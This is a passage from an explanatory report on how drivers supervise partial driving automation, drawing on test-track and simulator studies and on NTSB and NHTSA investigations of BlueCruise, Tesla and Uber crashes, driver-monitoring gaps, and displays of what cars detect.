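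The outcome may have affected how drivers rated their trust. Drivers given brief instructions, whose car stopped by itself, gave an average rating of about 6, compared with 4.5 in the other two experiments. But they had also heard less about the car's limits, so the higher rating may have come from the instructions. A rating taken just before the object appeared would have settled this, but it might have alerted the driver.

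Inattention may also explain some of the collisions. Eleven of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the lead car moved aside, or were unsure whether they had, although the video showed them looking toward it when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues mention inattentional blindness, the failure to perceive something one is looking at, as an alternative explanation, but argue that their drivers were paying attention and made a wrong prediction. Their argument fits the drivers who described waiting for the car to act better than it fits those who did not remember the first glimpse and so had about three seconds to see the object, realize that the car was not responding and steer.

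The drivers who crashed had also watched the road less carefully beforehand. In each of the three five-second periods before the object, 38% to 56% of the class-trained drivers who hit it glanced away at least once, compared with 7% to 25% of those who avoided it. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analyzed where the drivers had looked during the preceding half hour. Pipkorn and colleagues report that this analysis found three patterns linked to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at its center, and responding slowly to reminders. The most common was looking at the road too little, which 70% of the drivers who crashed had done.

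These findings do not rule out expectation as a cause. People who believe that a car will deal with obstacles have less reason to watch for them, so this belief could make drivers look away more often during the drive and wait longer at the end of it. Some of the 21 people with "eyes on the object" did see the obstacle early and wait. Others looked toward it without taking it in, and had only the last three seconds to stop relying on the car. The phrase therefore does not mean that all 21 watched the obstacle and waited for eleven seconds.

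It is also unclear exactly what the drivers expected. For half an hour their car had copied the lead car's movements, and the lead car had just driven around the object. A driver could have expected the XC90 to do the same without any belief about whether its sensors had detected the object. Six of the drivers with brief instructions had steered, and four of them said they had wanted the car to follow the lead car into the oncoming lane. If that expectation was common, telling drivers that the car does not detect objects on the road would not correct it, because they were not relying on the car to detect anything.

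The setting probably also influenced the drivers. They knew they were in a study, on a test track with researchers in the car, and could assume that nobody would let them come to harm. On a public road, fear would presumably make some of them act sooner. But real traffic often allows no early glimpse of a stopped car, and an owner has seen the car drive well for months rather than half an hour. Victor and colleagues do not claim that 28% of drivers would crash in ordinary traffic, and say they cannot tell how far the result applies there.

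### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce collisions. Nine of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel beforehand. In the fairest comparison group, 30 drivers who had attended the same class but could leave their hands free, seven crashed. With groups this small, the rule could have lowered the collision rate by as much as 16 percentage points or raised it by as much as 29, so the counts alone are weak evidence of its effect.

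The steering times are more informative. Drivers required to hold the wheel started to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holding the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, but not the time a driver spends waiting for the car to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that the requirement might still help when the automation steers wrongly, because a driver holding the wheel may resist the movement by reflex.

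### When the car asks the driver to take over

None of the Volvo experiments included a group that drove by hand, so they cannot show how many people would have hit an object revealed three seconds ahead without automation. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) helps fill this gap. In its later experiments, the car was fully responsible for driving, and drivers did not have to supervise it but had to take over on request. Nobody crashed when the car issued a take-over request before the same kind of event.

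Everyone responded to the request and was driving by hand when the object appeared. The event was therefore not too hard for a person who knew that avoiding the object was their job. This supports the idea that the supervisors crashed because they were unsure whose job it was, but it doesn't prove it. The request alerted the drivers, put their hands on the wheel and ended the automation, and the comparison cannot show which of these prevented the collisions.

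A request also needs to come early. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers looked at the road less than in manual driving, partly because they glanced at the instrument display. If the request had come three seconds before the car reached a stopped car, it might have drawn the driver's eyes away from the road when the driver most needed to watch it.

The researchers could time the request this way because they knew where the object was. A car on a public road cannot issue a request for an object it has not detected, though it might be able to for one that the software has registered with low confidence. It could also hand back control wherever it is likely to miss things, such as at high speed in the dark, without detecting any particular obstacle. That would work, but the driver would have to give up the automation in those conditions.

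### Drivers who expect no help

If false expectations were the only problem, supervising drivers who knew that the car would fail should respond as well as people driving by hand. Two simulator studies provide evidence on this. Participants in the silent-failure study by Mole and colleagues had good reason to expect a failure, because the car drifted in every trial and each trial lasted only 15 seconds. The failure was in the steering, so there was no obstacle to detect. In some trials, participants also had to count target letters in a stream of speech.

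The drivers took over before the end of about 86% of the trials, and in many of the others the drift was too mild to be urgent. But their timing varied a great deal, both between people and between trials for the same person, and it depended partly on whether they were also counting letters. Mole and colleagues' statistical model of this variation predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible steering failures. So even supervisors who expect a failure will sometimes take over too late, and an average reaction time that looks safe can hide these late takeovers.

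The Volvo drivers who had read the manual unexpectedly met a similar failure. Halfway through their drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane and stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds if the driver did nothing. Six of the 16 never steered back, though some may have seen no need to because the other lane had no traffic. All 16 had now seen the car make a plain mistake, yet five of them hit the garbage bag 15 minutes later. Victor and colleagues suggest that seeing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust had recovered in the meantime.

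In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph four times, by hand and with a hands-off Level 2 system, each in daylight and after dark. On every drive, three hazards developed fully, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and three remained potential hazards, such as a pedestrian who stopped short of the edge. The researchers told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to expect it to brake.

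Even so, people responded later with the system on. When driving by hand, most acted before a potential hazard became an actual one, but with the automation they tended to react afterward. After dark, they also noticed hazards later and were less likely to respond to them.

This result is evidence against explaining the delay by false expectations alone. Supervising itself seems to delay people, even when they have been told to expect no help. One possible reason is that supervisors can't make the small corrections that people make while driving by hand. A driver who sees a pedestrian near the curb can easily lift a foot from the accelerator, but a supervisor has to switch the automation off, and Lee and colleagues had asked participants to keep it on as much as possible. Under that instruction, it was sensible to wait and see whether the pedestrian would stop. We can't tell from the experiment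 how much of the delay came from the instruction. An employer who wants test operators to let the software drive for as long as possible to collect data may be giving them the same reason to wait.

The Leeds experiment also extends the Volvo ones. Its drivers met six events on every drive, so they knew that something would happen, and its hazards moved, while Volvo's stood still.

### Letting the person drive and the computer stand by

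If people supervise badly, one response is to swap roles, so that the person always drives and the computer steps in only when needed. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tried this with 91 students on a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology.

The drive lasted less than three minutes, and all the students also had to remember and enter numbers shown on a laptop beside the road display. Some supervised a Level 2 system, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove with a backup that could take control. One version did so whenever eye-tracking cameras showed the driver looking away from the road, while another did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Another group drove with no automation. A fallen tree lay in the road after one minute and a stalled motorcycle after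 two. The automation was programmed to drive straight through both, as though it had not detected them.

The supervisors failed to respond to 16 of the 52 obstacles they met (31%). In the backup groups, where the person drove, Cabrall and colleagues counted only three of 102 encounters (3%) in which the driver hit an obstacle without noticing it or trying to avoid it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers checked the recorded data for steering or braking by supervisors but relied on an experimenter's notes about whether backup drivers seemed aware of the obstacle. In five more collisions in the backup groups, nobody recorded whether the driver was aware. If all five count as failures to respond, the backup rate rises to 8%, still much lower than the supervisors' rate.

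Drivers with the automated backup hit obstacles 45 times in 102 encounters. In 19 of these collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from faults in how the system switched control between the person and the computer. The 12 students who drove without automation hit nothing, despite having the same distracting task. So the experiment supports the idea that people who are driving keep responding to obstacles, but the backup the researchers built made drivers less safe than having no backup. The researchers describe the results as showing only preliminary feasibility.

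Distraction explains more of the failures here than in the Volvo experiments. Supervisors counted as visually distracted for about three quarters of the drive, and drivers without automation for about half. Many supervisors may never have seen the tree, in which case they weren't waiting for the car to deal with it.

That may also be why a hand on the wheel helped in Delft but not at Volvo. In Delft, 10 of the 13 hands-off supervisors did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers also reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. The two Delft groups were about equally distracted, and Cabrall and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for driving. Such a reminder could well help a distracted driver who has just looked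 up, but the Volvo drivers were already looking at the road, and 9 of the 30 who drove under the hands-on rule crashed.

When the motorcycle appeared a minute later, only two of the 13 hands-off supervisors failed to respond, although they had about two seconds to act, compared with five for the tree. They had just driven through the tree and evidently no longer assumed that the car would avoid obstacles. The Volvo drivers who had seen their car drift benefited less from it, perhaps because a drift is little evidence of how the car handles obstacles, or because 15 uneventful minutes followed.

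Swapping the roles removes the supervisor's reason for waiting, since a person who is driving has no automation to wait for. But drivers could come to count on the backup whenever they looked away. Cabrall and colleagues therefore hid the backup from half of the students who had one and let them believe they were driving an ordinary car. These students were no less distracted than those who could see on the dashboard when the backup was active, but the drive lasted under three minutes, so neither group had much time to start relying on it. The owner of a real car would eventually notice that it steered by itself when they looked away. The backup would also still have to detect a stopped vehicle to brake for it.

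## What have crash investigations found?

The Volvo researchers could film their drivers and question them afterward, but investigators of a fatal highway crash have to work out what the automation detected, where the driver was looking and what the driver expected the car to do. Recorders in the car may hold evidence about the first two, but they don't record what the driver expected. A driver who trusts the car and reads a phone can leave much the same record as one who watches a stopped vehicle and waits for the car to brake, because neither brakes or steers.

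The NTSB report on BlueCruise covers two crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

### San Antonio: a clear view for 12 seconds

On the evening of February 24, a Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

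The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. The Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 210 feet, so the driver had roughly ten seconds to notice the Honda and start braking.

Another driver had come upon the Honda first and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. The NTSB said this was not a cut-out. She saw the crash in her mirror an estimated 5 to 15 seconds after changing lanes, so she had been too far ahead of the Mach-E to hide the Honda from its driver.

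Nobody knows whether the Mach-E's sensors detected the Honda. The module that should have saved the detection data and camera images recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module suddenly lost power, although police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterward. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested it. The NTSB lists the automation's inability to "detect and respond to" the Honda as a contributing cause, but the surviving data don't show whether the system failed to detect the Honda or detected it and failed to respond. Even if the sensors had detected the Honda, the Mach-E's cruise control would not have slowed for it at that speed.

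There is much better evidence of where the driver was looking. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and the car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked at the center screen three times, for a total of 4 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less. He had told police that he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

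The NTSB cites laboratory studies that bear on whether he could have recognized the Honda in one of those short looks. In these studies, people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, viewers could detect it with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of footage, but when only 1% of the clips did, they missed 57% of the hazards. Hazards are also rare for a driver on an almost empty highway, whether or not a computer is steering.

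The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because he relied too much on BlueCruise. It inferred this from his glances, the two alerts and signs that he knew the system well. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. This evidence establishes that he was not monitoring the road, but the reason is less clear, because people also stare at navigation screens when driving by hand. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers handled devices more, or looked away for longer, when partial automation was on. These studies make the NTSB's explanation plausible, but they don't show what this driver believed.

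The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He declined, through his attorney, to be interviewed by the NTSB. Nothing he said suggests that he recognized a stopped car and expected BlueCruise to brake for it, but the evidence doesn't entirely rule that out. When the second alert sounded, the Honda had already been in view for about four seconds. He presumably looked up, since the warning did not escalate, but the detailed gaze data start three seconds after the alert, and nobody knows what he saw during those three seconds.

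### How a glance resets the timer

During those last five seconds, the car's monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had programmed it to treat a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away. If the system detected the driver's eyes on the windshield for even 0.2 seconds, it restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without getting an alert, despite having their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

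None of the San Antonio driver's last glances exceeded 1.6 seconds, so a shorter limit would not have caught them. Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring protocol sets a limit of three seconds for a single look away, but it also adds glances together. A car should detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within thirty, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded ten seconds in total, but the data do not show whether he looked at the road for two seconds in between, so it is unclear whether he would have triggered the rule.

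Counting glances this way is a clear improvement for drivers who look away. It would not help a driver who watched the Honda for all 12 seconds and expected the car to stop, because that driver would satisfy every rule about gaze.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, apparently on a phone

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a broken-down Toyota Prius stood in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E traveling at 72.4 mph hit the Elantra and drove it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom had been standing beside the Elantra and the other getting out of it.

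This time the car saved two seconds of detection data. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. It registered no vehicle ahead in the next six readings, although a picture taken by the Mach-E's camera one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet away. The software registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level. The NTSB thinks this detection came from radar, because the camera system never reported a threat. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded.

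The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra from the driver. Without traffic in the way, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit. The Genesis was already in the next lane two seconds before impact, but the data do not show when it moved, and the NTSB did not determine whether this was a cut-out. The Mach-E was about 209 feet from the Elantra two seconds before impact and, under the NTSB's braking assumptions, needed about 195 feet to stop. If the Elantra had only just come into view then, even an alert driver could not have reacted in time to stop. The NTSB found that she had adequate opportunity to respond, based partly on the time an attentive driver would have had at 45 mph.

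According to the gaze data, the driver looked through the windshield throughout the last five seconds, and the monitoring system rated her attentive with high confidence. The system also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, which shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of it. Without the photograph, she would resemble the Volvo drivers who had their eyes on the obstacle and did nothing.

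To test how the system would classify such a position, NTSB investigators had a volunteer sit in another Mach-E in the driver's posture and look at a phone held above the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera on the steering column faces the driver and cannot capture what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so the driver could have used a phone without getting an alert. The NTSB thinks she probably did, though investigators never obtained her phone, and her records show no call or text at the time of the crash.

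Her beliefs about the car are harder to establish than the San Antonio driver's. She told police that it was in "auto drive" mode, which could mean only that a setting was on or that she believed the car was doing the driving. Investigators could not determine how much experience she had with it. The NTSB infers that she relied too heavily on the automation because she was probably using her phone and because, 26 seconds before impact, she received an alert for looking away.

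Alcohol complicates that inference, because she might have failed to respond in any car. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers account for roughly 30% of US traffic deaths, and most of those drivers had no partial automation to rely on. In its probable cause, the NTSB lists impairment first, then distraction stemming from overreliance, but the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

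### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The NTSB cited overreliance in the probable cause of every partial-automation crash it had investigated before these two. In most of them, the driver did not respond at all to an obvious hazard, and the NTSB inferred that the driver had disengaged. This inference is reasonable when the driver had plenty of time to respond, but a driver who was watching the road and waiting for the car to act would also have shown no response.

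The first crash was in Williston, Florida, in 2016. A truck turned across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, and the car drove into the side of the trailer. Tesla had not designed that version of Autopilot to identify crossing traffic, and the car neither braked nor warned the driver, who died. The car had no camera to track his eyes and measured only the force he applied to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, it detected that force for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. That suggests he rarely steered, but it doesn't show where he was looking when the truck appeared.

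The crash most like the Volvo experiments happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla was following another vehicle in slow traffic when that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a parked fire truck. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated from about 21 to 31 mph and hit the truck. Nobody was injured. In this kind of cut-out, the car's acceleration toward the obstacle is a sign to the driver that the car isn't trying to avoid it, but the sign comes only in the last few seconds.

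In Mountain View, California, two months later, a Tesla Model X steered out of its lane and struck the end of a concrete barrier at a highway exit, killing its driver. The NTSB calls this a clear example of intentional misuse, because the driver was playing a game on his phone. Before the crash, he had told family members that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier on earlier trips. He may have thought that it would not happen that day or that he would notice in time, but he already knew about the failure, so a better explanation of the system's limits would have told him little.

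### Tempe: a test operator and a detected pedestrian

The best-documented case of a professional supervisor is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A Volvo fitted with driving software that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Software's response |
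|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

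The sensors had therefore detected her in time. But the software discarded the history of her movement whenever it changed its classification, so it could not determine that she was crossing into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. They had also programmed the car not to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent a collision, and they had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. All of this left the operator to handle emergencies. Yet the software tracked an object it could not identify for more than five seconds and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

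A camera inside the car filmed the operator looking down for most of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television program, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or to hit her more slowly. As in San Antonio, the supervisor had looked away, and the footage cannot show what she would have expected the car to do if she had seen the woman early.

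Uber's staffing had made it easier for the operator to look away. Until October 2017 it had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. It then had one person do both jobs. Managers could have learned from the camera recordings that operators were using their phones, but they rarely reviewed them. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching automation that nearly always works.

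An employer can correct those things, but the owner of a Mach-E has no second person in the car and no manager to review the footage, and so depends on whatever monitoring the manufacturer has built in.

### What the NTSB recommended and how Ford replied

In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to Ford and two federal bodies. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow them.

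- **Ford** should revise driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that it adds up short distractions, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and issues alerts early enough to keep the eyes on the road. It should also require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system's speed-limit-based cruise control.
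- **NHTSA** should require monitoring of this kind in every new Level 2 car, along with recording of automation data and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash.
- **The Department of Transportation** should publish guidelines on the design of partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

Ford's initial response was noncommittal. A spokesperson quoted by Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The absence of defects is compatible with the NTSB's other findings, because a car can hit a stationary vehicle even when its emergency braking works as designed, if the braking was never expected to react to one at night and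 at highway speed.

The monitoring recommendations are well supported, because the two crashes exposed specific gaps that test programs elsewhere already cover. Euro NCAP's protocol, for example, includes phones held at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver apparently held hers. But most of the recommendations concern attention, and the two to Ford would not tell a driver which obstacles the car will ignore. The NTSB does acknowledge, citing the Volvo experiments, that drivers may see a hazard and still expect the car to respond. It wants the federal guidelines to address "known system limitations" and to keep drivers engaged by design, but it does not say how a manufacturer would do this for a driver who is already watching the road.

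Before Ford sold the system, some drivers in its research misunderstood certain features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings, according to confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford told the newspaper that it then improved the dashboard graphics and alerts, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research has shown confusion since the launch. This research is better evidence about what drivers think than any crash record, because researchers can question drivers who have not just been in a fatal crash. But the documents concern an unfinished product and do not show that either driver in the 2024 crashes misunderstood BlueCruise.

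### What crash data leave out

Even the longer of the two BlueCruise recordings would have started too late to capture the delay seen in the Volvo experiments, where drivers typically showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object. The Mach-E data include five seconds of gaze data, two seconds of detection data and one still image of the driver's face. If a driver noticed a stopped car seven seconds away and then waited, the data would not include the first sign of recognition.

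A 2024 US federal rule extends the basic crash record from 5 to 20 seconds but does not require data on partial automation. According to the NTSB, recorders in the European Union must cover safety systems such as emergency braking and cruise control for the 30 seconds before a crash. Longer recordings of gaze, hands and pedals, matched to what the software had detected, would let investigators identify drivers who looked at an obstacle for several seconds and did nothing. Investigators would still have to ask those drivers what they were thinking, and after a death, a driver facing prosecution or a lawsuit has good reason not to answer.

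Investigators also don't learn of every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Neither that total nor the handful of investigated deaths can show how often drivers see an obstacle and wait for the car to respond, because those who then brake just in time have nothing to report. The published findings include strong evidence of drivers who looked away, but no confirmed case of a driver who recognized the obstacle and left it to the car. Because the recorders save so little, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

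### Who gets the blame

When there is this little evidence about a driver's state of mind, people default to the rule that the driver is responsible. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked members of the public to divide responsibility for crashes among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. Participants recognized that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

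The researchers consider this unreasonable because it is unfair to hold people to a task that the automation has made much harder. One can reply that drivers choose to switch the system on, and that the San Antonio driver had ten seconds, when a look at the road would probably have been enough. The researchers' argument is stronger when a cut-out leaves only two or three seconds, or when the driver's manual didn't mention that the car would not slow down.

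After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. They did not charge Uber, which had removed the second operator and added the one-second delay.

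## How could a car tell its supervisor what it has missed?

Detection software produces a list of the objects it has found. If it misses a stopped van, the list is the same as it would be if the van weren't there, so the driver or the car needs another source of information to discover the miss.

Missed-object feedback is information that the car has failed, or may have failed, to detect something. One way to provide it is a display that marks the objects the car has detected, so that the driver can notice when one is missing. The car can also estimate how well its sensors are working, compare the detector's list of objects with a second source, or leave the search for misses until after the drive.

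### Marking the objects the car has found

A detection display shows the position and type of each object the car has detected, either on a screen or with markers projected onto the windshield. The driver compares the display with the road. If a van is in the lane but not on the display, the car may have missed it.

This only works if the driver has already seen the van. Otherwise, the driver sees an empty lane on the screen and is falsely reassured.

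Two Tesla drivers described what a missing mark is like. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on the 103 interviews with Tesla users mentioned earlier, specifically their answers about when and why Autopilot or FSD Beta gets switched off. In a keyword count, objects and events such as parked cars, debris and pedestrians came up 149 times, more than any other category except a broad group of turns at intersections.

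One driver approached a passing train manually and then switched on FSD Beta. The screen showed the train as a line of semi-trucks, a fairly harmless error since the car should wait for either. But then the trucks disappeared from the screen and the car began to accelerate toward the train, so the driver braked. The disappearance was a good clue that the car was no longer detecting the train, but the driver could also feel the car accelerating, and the account doesn't show which of the two prompted the braking.

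The other driver did not notice an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out. The driver said that there was "nothing visual here," apparently meaning that the object wasn't shown on the screen, and that the car would have hit it. The object's absence from the screen helped explain why the car hadn't reacted, but it hadn't alerted the driver.

Both accounts are from memory, and nobody checked them against the cars' data. They do show that a screen can be blank when there is an obstacle the car could hit.

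Designers also have to decide how much evidence the car needs before its display shows an object. In the Philadelphia crash, a display limited to high-confidence detections would never have shown the stopped Elantra, and one that included every detection would have shown it too late to help. A display that accepts weak evidence will also show things that aren't there, but one that requires strong evidence will leave out many distant vehicles that the car goes on to detect in good time. Drivers will then learn that a missing mark is usually no cause for concern.

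### A drawn object does not promise braking

Even a correct drawing can mislead a driver. Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling at 70 mph. If the car drew one on its screen at that speed, a driver could reasonably conclude that the car had seen it and would therefore stop.

This kind of miss is much easier to report, because the car has the information. Its display could show a vehicle in one color while the car is slowing for it and in another while it isn't. Above 65 mph, the car could also display a notice that cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles, which would require no detection. In Tempe, an earlier alert could have warned the operator of something ahead that the software couldn't identify.

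Showing the car's intentions poses a separate problem because they change. If a car will start braking 80 meters from a stopped truck, the display correctly marks the car as "not slowing" at 150 meters. The driver still has to know when the mark should have changed.

### Tesla's generated picture

Tesla recently changed its display in a way that makes a missing mark harder to interpret. On November 21, 2026, it began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving to owners in its early-access program, with a wide release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla says that one visualization, Reality View, replaces "all of the explicit model signals." Reality View shows the car from a virtual camera above it.

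An AI model generates this picture. It does not come directly from camera or radar data, and it lags about a second behind the view through the window, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 meters in that second. If a van changes lane and reveals a stopped car three seconds away, the driver has about two seconds left when the screen shows it.

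The "explicit model signals" were presumably separate outputs, such as the individual vehicles that the older display drew. If so, the new picture is no longer a list of detections. A generative model produces a scene that looks plausible given its inputs, so it might draw a stopped car that the driving software isn't responding to, or leave out one that the software has detected. Tesla doesn't explain in its release notes how closely the picture matches the information the driving software uses. Until it does, a car on the screen isn't good evidence that the software will respond to it.

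TechRadar suggests that the main aim of the display is to give drivers confidence that the car sees the world correctly. That aim is good only if the picture becomes less convincing when the car sees less. A crude drawing that flickers or shows a train as trucks at least lets the driver notice that something is wrong.

Reality View does usefully show the car's plan. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, explains that it shows where the software plans to turn or park, whereas an earlier parking display drew outlines of nearby objects. For a driver waiting to see whether the car will steer around an obstacle, the planned path is more relevant than a drawing of the obstacle. But if the path runs straight toward a stopped car, the driver still can't tell whether their own car plans to stop first, unless the display also shows its planned speed.

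The driver has to look at a screen for all of this. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, treats the feature as a party trick that competes with the road for the driver's attention. Trials with drivers are needed to show whether displays of this kind help or hurt.

### Warning that the sensors are working badly

A car can't list the objects it has missed, but it may be able to recognize conditions that make it likely to miss them, such as fog. Its software can look for glare, low contrast or a dirty lens, and check whether its confidence in the objects it does detect has dropped. The car can then warn the driver that its detection is poor, or mark a particular object as uncertain.

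A general warning covers even objects that the detector has missed entirely. But it doesn't tell the driver where to look, and it works only if the car can detect that its view is poor. If the software estimates visibility from the same cameras whose view is impaired, it can miss both the obstacle and the poor visibility. Confidence scores have a further weakness, because the software scores only the objects it has detected, and it can assign a high score when it is wrong.

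Drivers also need to understand the warning. One of the interviewed Tesla drivers knew that Autopilot would start "chirping" when water covered the cameras. Another described being on an empty freeway at night when a red steering wheel and an order to take over appeared, for no reason the driver could see. An alert like that gets the driver's hands on the wheel but doesn't show what the car is having trouble with.

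NHTSA has been investigating how well Tesla's warnings work in poor visibility. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor, which the agency calls a degradation detection system. The agency opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes.

Investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time the first stage ended on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's summary of that stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the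 warning failed too, when the driver most needed it.

On June 28, 2024, Tesla started work on an update to improve detection of poor visibility. It had reported the fatal crash the day before, seven months after it happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines a suspected defect in more depth. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. The agency has not concluded that the cars are defective.

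On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it writes that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. Several of the questions concern what the car told them:

- Why did Tesla change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?
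- How long does the system take to recognize poor visibility once it comes into view, and how long after that does it alert the driver?
- How often does it raise false alarms, how often does it miss poor visibility, and did changes made to reduce false alarms increase the misses?
- What would the screen have shown just before and during each crash?

The last of these could be especially informative, because the display may have misled the driver if it still drew a vehicle ahead that the software had lost, or showed an empty road without any warning. The question about the chime concerns the usual trade-off between annoying drivers and failing to alert them. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, and the agency has asked for the evidence behind it.

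The agency also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize. Tesla can answer that from tests, because its engineers know when they have driven a car into fog. A car on the road has no independent source of information about the conditions around it, so it cannot make the same comparison.

What drivers have heard elsewhere can also make a quiet yellow alert less effective. The letter lists public statements for Tesla to confirm or correct, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions," a reply to someone who had written that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

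Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the investigation but mentions no outcome. As of early December, there was no news of a recall or of the agency closing the case.

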